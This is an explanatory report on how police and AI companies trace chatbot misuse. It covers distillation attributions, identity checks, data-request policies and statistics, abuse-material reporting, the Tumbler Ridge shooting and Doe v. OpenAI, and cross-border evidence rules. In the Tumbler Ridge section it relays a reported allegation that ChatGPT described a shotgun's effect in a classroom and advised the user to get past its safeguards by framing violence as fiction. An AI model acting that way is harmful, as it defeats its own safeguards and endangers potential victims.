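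Some resellers can also make innocent customers look like suspects. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A customer who only wanted a discount could be the registered holder of an account that someone else used for an attack.

Payment records help less when the account holder used a prepaid card, cryptocurrency or a stolen credit card. A prepaid gift card bought with cash isn't linked to a name. The issuer may know which shop sold it and when, but the shop may have recorded over its camera footage by the time the police ask. Cryptocurrency can be easier to trace, because investigators can sometimes follow bitcoin payments to an exchange, such as Coinbase, that keeps records of its customers' identities. A stolen credit card leads investigators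 to the card's owner instead of the account holder.

### How Anthropic attributed the copying of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

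The names on the accounts were useless, so Anthropic looked for links between the accounts by comparing network addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Each of the three companies being traced also left more specific evidence.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns. Anthropic used request data to trace some of these accounts to particular researchers. Request data also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic linked traffic to MiniMax partly because the timing fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

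Shared payment methods are especially useful to someone with subpoena power. If 200 accounts under false names are paid for with five cards, an investigator can send five subpoenas to banks instead of trying to trace 200 names.

Large operations also have more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each account has a 1 percent chance of exposing its real owner, for example because an employee once logs in from the office. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 accounts exposes its owner is about 87 percent, compared with 1 percent for a swindler with a single account.

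The September report covers seven Chinese companies, and Anthropic gives traffic totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company copied most per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
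| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization before acting, so it can ban them as a group.

The report also describes users who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had presented Claude's answers as its own. If one of those customers had asked for help with a crime, Anthropic would have had the prompt, but only Moonshot could have linked it to the customer.

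Anthropic's attributions are plausible because several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Still, Anthropic competes with these companies and has published its conclusions without most of the underlying records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that online commentators were skeptical in February. But they mostly mocked Anthropic for its own use of other people's data, which is irrelevant to who sent the requests. A judge would want to see the network addresses and card numbers. To hold an individual liable, a plaintiff would also need evidence of who at the company ran the accounts.

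### Models without a provider

None of this works if the swindler downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, because no AI company received his prompts or has logs of them that it could be compelled to disclose. The website that offered the model may have recorded the download, but many people download popular models, and most of them have done nothing wrong.

If every AI provider reports that it can't find the grandchild letter, the detective may not know whether the swindler used a downloaded model or a provider deleted the chat. Her best evidence would then be the email account, the bank account and eventually the swindler's own computer. If he rented a computer from a cloud company to run the model, that company would have a billing record.

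### Identity checks

A company that receives a subpoena can disclose only the information it has collected. Banks have to verify customers' identities before opening an account, and some AI providers have begun to do the same for some users. These know-your-customer checks require evidence of identity as well as a name.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a process in which a user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic requires verification for certain capabilities and as part of "routine platform integrity checks". According to the September report, it can also require verification after signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

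API customers can now pass the identity check on to their own customers. Anthropic offers a link that sends an end customer of Claude Platform on AWS to a verification portal. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a verified status for API customers, which requires a representative of the organization to show a government ID.

An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the ID photographs. Anthropic doesn't store them but can view them through Persona's platform. Anthropic promises to share verification data with outsiders only when valid legal process requires it. If the Stored Communications Act covers Anthropic, police could subpoena the verified name, but they would probably need a court order for the passport photograph and the selfie, which aren't on the Act's list of subscriber information. The Act might not cover Persona, because it checks documents and doesn't carry users' messages.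 In that case, police could try to subpoena the photographs directly from Persona.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

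The government cited national security without publicly explaining its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, discusses the order's legal basis in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Just Security calls the controls "unprecedented" in its summary of the article.

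Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

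Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have been enough to comply with the order, though the order is sometimes taken as an argument for checking everyone's identity. Most American driving licences don't show whether the holder is a citizen. A check on Legion's representative would have confirmed that Legion was an American company but revealed nothing about its Canadian developers. To comply without shutting off access for everyone, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person using every key, including through other companies' apps. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls. For an API customer, that could mean collecting passports from its own users.

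### Cloud proposals and China's real-name rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who used their computers to train powerful AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal applied to rented computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have covered ordinary API access to a finished model.

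Such a rule would be most useful against a foreign scammer who runs a downloaded model on a rented American computer, since the cloud company would have the scammer's verified name. It wouldn't help identify someone who runs a model on a home computer. It would also affect Americans, because a cloud company can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, prohibits companies from providing services such as messaging to users who don't give their real identity. Rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023 require companies to verify users through a phone number, an identity card number or a government identity service. Chinese phone numbers are registered to real people, so the police can identify a chatbot user even if the company has only the user's number.

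Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to use a state-run digital identity that gives a website a code instead of their personal details. This reduces what a hacker could steal from the website, but it gives the state a central record of who uses which service. The government could then identify a critic without the website's cooperation.

Real-name rules help only if an investigator can get the records from the company that checked the name. Moonshot may well know the phone numbers of the users whose requests it forwarded to Claude, but Anthropic saw only the fraudulent accounts.

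### Are identity checks worth it?

In a case like the Ohio fraud, verifying users' identities at sign-up could save the detective weeks. The letter-writing app's response to her subpoena might then contain the swindler's name instead of a throwaway email address. The check would probably also deter some swindlers from signing up.

The argument for checks is stronger for dangerous scientific work. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new painkillers or to weapons. A prompt filter can't reliably detect which one the user intends. Knowing whether the user works at a hospital or at a laboratory suspected of weapons research would help. Anthropic concludes that providers should offer the most capable biology tools only to users they have vetted.

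However, a store of passports and selfies is an attractive target for hackers, and users can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. When Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users already feared the company would store their data or use it for something else.

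Identity checks also exclude people. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, temporary paper IDs or digital licences, and roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official ID. A refugee waiting for papers could lose access to a tool that people around them use. Someone who has an ID could also lose access if they would rather not connect it to questions about an illness or an abusive partner.

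Serious criminals can use other people's identities. The September report describes a group that had a stock of verified accounts on other services and identity documents stolen from its victims. Checks on customers would not have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates either, because the keys they used were stolen from genuine companies.

The balance depends on whom the provider checks. In the earlier example of a provider with one million accounts and 100 misusers, checking everyone means collecting 10,000 IDs for each misuser. Checking only the 10,098 accounts that the detector flagged means collecting about 102 IDs for each misuser among them. A breach would do far less damage if the provider held only this smaller set of IDs.

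But an identity check is much less useful to an investigator if it comes only after a warning sign. The swindler can ignore the request for a passport and accept the ban. That stops the misuse on that account, but a subpoena still produces only the false name he gave when he signed up.

A sensible compromise would be to verify the identities of customers who resell access or use the most dangerous capabilities, but not those of ordinary chatbot users. Resellers are a good place to start because one unverified reseller can hide a dozen users or thousands. A provider could also require resellers to keep records of their own customers, so that an investigator can trace a key past the reseller. These checks would not have identified someone who used an ordinary chatbot account to write the grandchild letter, so the detective would still have to trace the money.

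## How AI companies handle requests and when they report users themselves

Suppose the Ohio detective finds an email address by tracing the pensioners' money, and she suspects that the swindler used it to open a ChatGPT account. She can now send OpenAI a request that names an account. How long she waits, and whether the swindler learns of the request, will depend partly on OpenAI's own procedures.

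The company may also have reported the account already. AI companies send the authorities far more reports about users than they receive requests for user data, mostly because US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material. They can also alert the police when a user seems about to hurt someone. OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that it ignored signs that a user was dangerous.

### From the portal to the data

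OpenAI accepts government requests only through Kodex, an online portal. Anthropic takes them by email, according to Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests*.

The detective should start with a preservation request, because the swindler could delete the chats at any time and she doesn't need a judge's approval to send one. OpenAI will preserve the account's data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if she renews the request. If she sends it on 20 March and renews it once, the data should survive until 16 September. She can't see any of the data yet, and the request doesn't cover chats the swindler has after she sends it.

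She then uploads a subpoena or a warrant. It must identify the account, the officer, the records she wants and the period they cover. OpenAI checks that the document is valid and legally sufficient for the records requested. If she uploads a subpoena for "everything in the account", she should expect a name and payment details but no chats.

OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their information, unless the law forbids it or an exception applies. The warning gives users time to hire a lawyer, but someone who has committed fraud could also use it to empty a bank account and wipe a laptop. Investigators therefore need a gag order to prevent the warning. Under section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a judge must issue one if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously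 jeopardize the investigation. The last ground would cover most fraud cases. The judge decides how long the gag order lasts, and a 2017 Justice Department policy told federal prosecutors to request no more than a year in ordinary cases.

A detective who can subpoena a user's name without a judge's approval may therefore still need a judge to issue a gag order that keeps the subpoena secret. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge considers only what would happen if the user found out, not whether the detective has good reason to want the name. The detective should also ask for the order early, because OpenAI may tell a user even about a preservation request "when circumstances warrant".

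When a gag order applies, OpenAI notifies the user after it expires. By then the user can't prevent the disclosure, although a defendant can still try to keep the evidence out of a trial. An email notice is useless, whenever it arrives, to someone who signed up with a throwaway address and never checks it. An anonymous critic of the government who misses the notice could lose the only chance to object, while a swindler loses little.

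OpenAI makes a looser promise about civil subpoenas, saying it will notify users "where legally possible and appropriate".

### What the published policies promise

The table compares what four companies say they require from US authorities. xAI now handles these requests under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

| Company | For account records | For prompts and replies | Notice to the user |
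|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subpoena, court order or warrant | Warrant or equivalent | Before disclosure, or after a gag ends. Exceptions include emergencies and compromised accounts |
| Anthropic | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena | Valid legal process, such as a warrant | Yes, except where the law forbids it, in emergencies, or if a child is at risk |
| SpaceXSI | Subpoena, court order or warrant | No separate rule | Not mentioned |
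| Google | Subpoena for basic details, court order for other records | Warrant in criminal cases | By email before disclosure, or after a gag ends. Possible exceptions for emergencies and disabled or hijacked accounts |

Google's policy follows the SCA most closely, with a separate rule for each type of record. OpenAI's policy groups all non-content records together, so an officer might think a subpoena is enough for a complete usage log, although the SCA requires a court order or a warrant.

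Anthropic doesn't explicitly promise to require a warrant before disclosing users' prompts. It probably does require one in practice, since Stanford CIS (2026) describes a warrant requirement as standard for technology companies. A written commitment would still be better for users, because they could hold the company to it.

SpaceXSI's policy is the vaguest, because it has no separate rule for conversations with Grok. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement*, which cover the social network, require a warrant for the contents of communications. If X counts Grok chats inside X as communications, people who use Grok there may have a clearer promise than people who use Grok's own app.

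Google's exception for disabled accounts could matter a great deal in misuse cases because AI companies routinely ban accounts they suspect of misuse. If an AI company had a similar rule, many of the users police are most likely to ask about would get no warning, including those banned by mistake.

If the tutoring firm's homework app ran on Claude, the firm would probably hear about an investigation before the pupil did, because Anthropic generally refers the police to its business customers. The firm could then decide whether to tell the pupil.

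### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the same period two years later, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Its table omits the first half of 2025. OpenAI counts a request as answered if it disclosed any data.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total received |
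|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29, of which 18 answered (62%) | 8, of which 6 answered (75%) | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57, of which 43 answered (75%) | 13, of which 10 answered (77%) | 1, answered | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224, of which 146 answered (65%) | 75, of which 62 answered (83%) | 10, of which 1 answered (10%) | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

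OpenAI's page for 2026 doesn't state how many requests the company answered.

Much of the early growth in requests probably came from ChatGPT's growing popularity. Requests rose about 4.4-fold between late 2024 and late 2025. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* quotes a company executive who said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's weekly users had quadrupled in a year. Requests per user therefore hardly changed.

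The next increase is harder to explain that way, because the number of requests grew to 2.6 times its previous level within six months. The Maine warrant became public in October 2025, and news coverage of it may have shown other investigators that OpenAI could answer such requests.

In late 2025, OpenAI answered a larger share of content requests than of non-content requests. One likely reason is that a judge reviews a warrant before it is issued, while an officer can issue a badly drafted subpoena without anyone checking it. Some subpoenas may also have been for email addresses that had no ChatGPT account. The 146 non-content requests that OpenAI answered covered 307 accounts, or about two per request.

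Anthropic gets far fewer requests, and received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and answered seven. It also received two content requests covering eight accounts and answered both. It received no emergency requests and seven requests to preserve data. The report covering the second half of 2025 was still the newest on Anthropic's transparency page when the company last updated the page on 23 July 2026.

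Anthropic answered seven of 20 non-content requests (35 percent), compared with 65 percent for OpenAI. The sample is small, but a company with an average answer rate of 65 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of answering so few. Some of the difference may be because Anthropic redirected police to its business customers, which make up much of its trade. Anthropic may also have rejected more requests or already deleted the data.

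These numbers are still small for a technology company. Microsoft received 5,587 demands for consumer data from US law enforcement in the second half of 2025, 18 times OpenAI's total from all governments. Microsoft also runs email services, which police have been searching for decades.

The counts don't show what the police were investigating. A demand for a murder suspect's chats about an alibi and a demand for chats in which a swindler asked the model for a letter would each count as one content request, though only the swindler misused the model. A reverse warrant would also count as one request, even if the company had to search everyone's conversations to answer it. The reports also don't show how many users received notice or how many requests came with a gag order.

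The table also omits civil demands. It doesn't count the 20 million conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to produce in the copyright litigation, because newspapers and authors requested them. National security demands appear only as ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for late 2025, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to nearly the total of its other government requests.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

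OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, about 159 for every government request it received. Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. NCMEC then passes the report to the police.

These reports can identify a user without a subpoena. OpenAI's reports may include information about the user along with the illegal material. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI wrote that its reports include names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. It has also added network addresses and session data so that police can locate the user. The company keeps this data for 12 months, as a 2024 law requires.

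If the police then want the rest of the account, they need a warrant. In its instructions for officers, Anthropic asks for the NCMEC report number, if there is one, so that it can connect the request with its earlier report.

The large AI companies look for abuse material, although the law doesn't require them to. Anthropic computes a code from each uploaded image and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, a technique called hash matching. It also uses a classifier to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier.

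The totals are not a reliable measure of how much abuse is taking place. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later, a 79-fold increase that far exceeded the growth in users. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports separately. Detection has also changed. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described only a search for known images. By the time it reported 5,005 pieces for the second half, it had added classifiers.

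The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own servers. Police who receive a report can look at what the company's staff already looked at, but may need a warrant to go further. Federal appeals courts disagree about images that software flagged as matches but no employee opened. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that police need a warrant to view them. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, had ruled in 2020 that they don't.

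### Emergency requests

An officer who believes someone's life is in danger can ask a company for data without a legal order, though the company may refuse. OpenAI requires the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get an order, and show how the data would help. Google lists bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings and missing persons as examples of such emergencies.

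The grandchild fraud would not normally qualify, because losing one's savings isn't a threat to life. If one of the pensioners had set off to meet the supposed grandchild and disappeared, the detective could ask OpenAI for the account's recent session data the same day.

OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies that officers reported to it in late 2025. The company may examine such requests strictly, or it may often have had nothing useful to disclose. Its reports don't give the reasons for refusal.

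### Tumbler Ridge

A company can also contact the police without being asked. By 2025 OpenAI had a policy for this, described in CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Human reviewers examined chats in which a user seemed to intend to hurt someone else, and could report an imminent threat. OpenAI didn't automatically refer users at risk of harming themselves.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. The following February, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot and killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge.

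O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

Some employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the review team had recommended a referral and management had refused. The province argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these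 allegations.

Outsiders can't judge the reviewers' decision without knowing what they read. In September, Mother Jones reported that in the conversations, ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. But the magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

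The province had asked OpenAI for the chats, and the company refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the attorney general, Niki Sharma, as saying, "We should all be asking them why." One possible reason is the SCA. If it covers OpenAI, the company can't give content to a government merely because it asks, even when the user is dead. The lawsuit may get the province the chats, because a court can order a defendant to produce evidence from its own files. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' and families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

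### New rules for alerting the police

OpenAI told Canada that it had already loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider violence imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it found the account today. Global News asked when the new criteria had taken effect and got no answer, so it is unclear whether the change came before or after the shooting.

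OpenAI's current procedure, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), starts when software flags a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if that investigation finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Canadian ministers were disappointed after a meeting with OpenAI, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Solomon also asked the company to re-examine messages it had flagged over the previous year but not referred. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was already doing so, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

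In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to include chatbots in a new version of a bill that Parliament had twice failed to pass. CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic, argued that OpenAI's promises needed to be backed by enforceable duties because the company had not explained how it would keep its promises. Seven months after the shooting, British Columbia was still asking Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

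### *Doe v. OpenAI*

Jane Doe, a woman in San Francisco, sued OpenAI in April 2026 over an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and wrote dozens of fake psychological reports about her. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and gave her 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

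On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it apologized and restored the account. Doe knows this because he secretly copied her on his emails to the company.

In November she wrote to OpenAI, gave his name and email address, and asked it to ban him permanently. A support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. He threatened her repeatedly over the following weeks, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A day after she sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

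The complaint is less clear about what OpenAI's reviewer could have seen in August. According to its introduction, the account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". The evidence is a screenshot that the man sent Doe around 25 September, and the same title appears later in the complaint as a sign that he was getting worse after OpenAI restored his account. If he started that conversation in September, the reviewer could not have read it.

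Doe also alleges that OpenAI failed to give prosecutors his records. This looks like the weakest part of her case. The prosecutors knew who he was and could have obtained a warrant. Without one, the SCA would probably have barred OpenAI from sending them his chats unless there was an emergency.

Her complaint about the ignored warning is much stronger. The victim had identified the user and described what he was doing, so OpenAI didn't need to search anyone's conversations or predict who might become violent. It could have banned him without disclosing anything to anyone.

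She also wants a court to make OpenAI warn people whom its own records identify as targets. California already places a similar duty on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. However, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess the danger, while a reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger and may be unable to tell which "Sarah" the stranger is angry with.

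### The objection that private monitoring replaces a judge

The police must convince a judge that there is probable cause before they can read someone's chats, but an AI company can scan every conversation using its own criteria and send the worst ones to the police. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026) raises this concern about Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company share consumers' conversations with law enforcement on a "good faith belief" without a court order.

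The objection is weak when a user says he is about to attack a school. Police can enter a house without a warrant in such an emergency, and few people would want a company to wait. The objection becomes stronger as the criteria for reporting loosen. A novelist drafting a scene about a school shooting may type much the same words as someone who disguises a plan as fiction. If neither mentions a time or place, a reviewer has little evidence to tell them apart, and a mistake could send armed police to the novelist's home.

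AI companies make mistakes about users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received, about 11 percent. Most bans have nothing to do with violence, and users who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't. Still, unlike a ban, which a user can appeal, a police visit can't be undone.

The safeguards for government requests mostly don't apply when a company reports a user on its own initiative. OpenAI's promise to notify users covers only government demands. Its transparency page has no figure for the referrals it makes itself, although O'Leary promised Canada "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". A court may never review a referral that doesn't lead to charges.

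A company could reduce the harm by disclosing less. In an emergency, it could give the police a name, an address and the few messages that caused alarm, and leave them to seek a warrant for the rest of the account. A judge would then see the evidence before the police read months of conversation. The company could also notify the user once the danger had passed and publish how many people it reported and how many of those reports proved groundless.

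According to CIPPIC, Canada's discussions with OpenAI reportedly covered a plan for outside Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Independent experts might be more consistent than a company that fears lawsuits. But if they worked for the government, the government would be reading private chats before anyone had shown grounds for a search.

American legislators would face a similar problem if they required companies to scan for violent plans. Courts have generally refused to treat companies that report child abuse material as agents of the government, partly because the law does not require them to look for it. A company legally required to scan might count as a government agent, and its searches could then require a warrant. A duty to report only threats that a company's staff had already found would be easier to defend, but a company could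 avoid that duty by looking less carefully.

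## Requests that cross borders

The swindler behind the grandchild letters may live in Lisbon, outside an Ohio court's jurisdiction. To get data from another country, an investigator can ask that country's government to collect it or send a demand directly to the company that holds it. The first method is slow, but officials and usually a judge in the second country review the request. A direct demand is faster, mostly because it gets less of that review.

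The table lists the main routes as of early December 2026.

| Route | Who receives the demand | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaty | The other country's government | Usually none | In use |
| US order under the CLOUD Act | A company subject to US jurisdiction | Set in the order | In force since 2018 |
| Executive agreement under the CLOUD Act | A company in the partner country | Set in the order | In force with Britain and Australia |
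| EU production order | The company's office or representative in another EU country | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applicable since 18 August 2026 |
| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | The company for subscriber information, or its government | 30 days for a direct order | Not in force |
| UN cybercrime convention | The other country's government | None fixed | Not in force |

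### Mutual legal assistance

A mutual legal assistance treaty commits two governments to collect evidence for each other's criminal cases. If Brazilian police want a ChatGPT user's prompts, Brazil's justice ministry sends a request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Lawyers there check it and may ask for more facts. A federal prosecutor then applies to a US judge, who must find probable cause by American standards before issuing a warrant. OpenAI gives the data to the US authorities, and they forward it to Brazil.

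Treaties typically let a government refuse a request if the case concerns a political offence, or if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Some also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

A White House review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. OpenAI promises to preserve an account's data for 180 days, which is about four months less.

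### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and a federal appeals court later agreed that the Stored Communications Act did not reach them. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, objects to descriptions of the Act as a new surveillance power, because it left the standards for compelling data unchanged. Investigators still need a warrant to obtain a user's prompts, even when the server is abroad.

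The Act also lets the United States sign executive agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. No US court reviews the individual orders (Balsillie Papers, *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, 2026). Orders must concern serious crimes and may not infringe freedom of speech. Foreign governments may target only non-Americans outside the United States. A company that objects to a British order can complain to the British authorities and then to the US government, which can block the order.

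Britain has used its agreement mainly for wiretaps. According to a Justice Department report to Congress, it had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests by October 2024, nearly all for live interception, while US agencies had sent British companies 63. British agencies could in principle intercept a suspect's future prompts in the same way.

The United States has no such agreement with Canada or the EU. Talks with Canada have stalled, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that political events in 2026 froze negotiations with the EU.

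### The e-Evidence Regulation

Investigators in one EU country can now send a European Production Order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. The company must answer even if it keeps the data elsewhere. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* notes that Denmark is the only member state outside the system.

According to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026), a public prosecutor can issue an order for subscriber information, or for an IP address needed only to identify someone. For content and other traffic data, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the suspected offence must either carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list made up mainly of attacks on computer systems.

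The company receives a certificate instead of the order, so it may not see the facts behind the demand. It can object that the certificate contains an obvious error, that it doesn't have the data, or that complying would break another country's law. A company that refuses without a valid reason risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The authorities of the country where the company has its representative can also refuse the order within ten days, for instance because it would violate legal privilege, press freedom or fundamental rights. In an emergency the company has to hand over the data within eight hours, and the authorities then have 96 hours to object to its use. But they receive notice only of orders for content or traffic data, and not if the suspect lives in the country that issued the order and the offence took place there.

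If an investigator only wants to stop the company from deleting data, a preservation order lasts 60 days and can run for another 30.

Many governments were late preparing for the new system. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states for failing to report that they had fully adopted the accompanying directive. On the day the regulation became applicable, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Until a company has designated a representative, a prosecutor may not know where to send an order.

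#### Does it cover AI services?

The regulation covers email, messaging and internet infrastructure. It also covers other online services if they let users communicate with each other, or if they store or process data for users and storage is a "defining component" of the service.

An ordinary chatbot fails the first test because the user communicates only with the provider's model, though one with group chats could pass. The chatbot easily meets the processing part of the second test. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) describes processing as using computer power "to produce or alter data", and a language model does this when it responds to a prompt.

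It is hard to say whether storage is a defining component of ChatGPT. Users rely on storage when they return to old conversations or keep uploaded files. The law firm ZwillGen reads the definition as covering many cloud-based software services. But the preamble excludes online legal and accounting services, even though their clients may also send documents for the firm to keep. OpenAI could argue by analogy that people use ChatGPT to get answers and that saved chats are a convenience.

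A chatbot with a searchable history probably falls within the definition, because its users can keep their work there for years. An API alone probably falls outside it. OpenAI, for example, logs API traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, not to store data for the customer. The argument for coverage is stronger if the customer also saves files on OpenAI's servers.

The regulation may cover an API customer even if it doesn't cover the AI provider. According to Heuking (2024), it has no exemption for small firms. For example, if a tutoring firm markets an API-based homework app in Spain and stores pupils' essays, a Spanish prosecutor could order it to disclose a pupil's name.

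### Two treaties awaiting ratification

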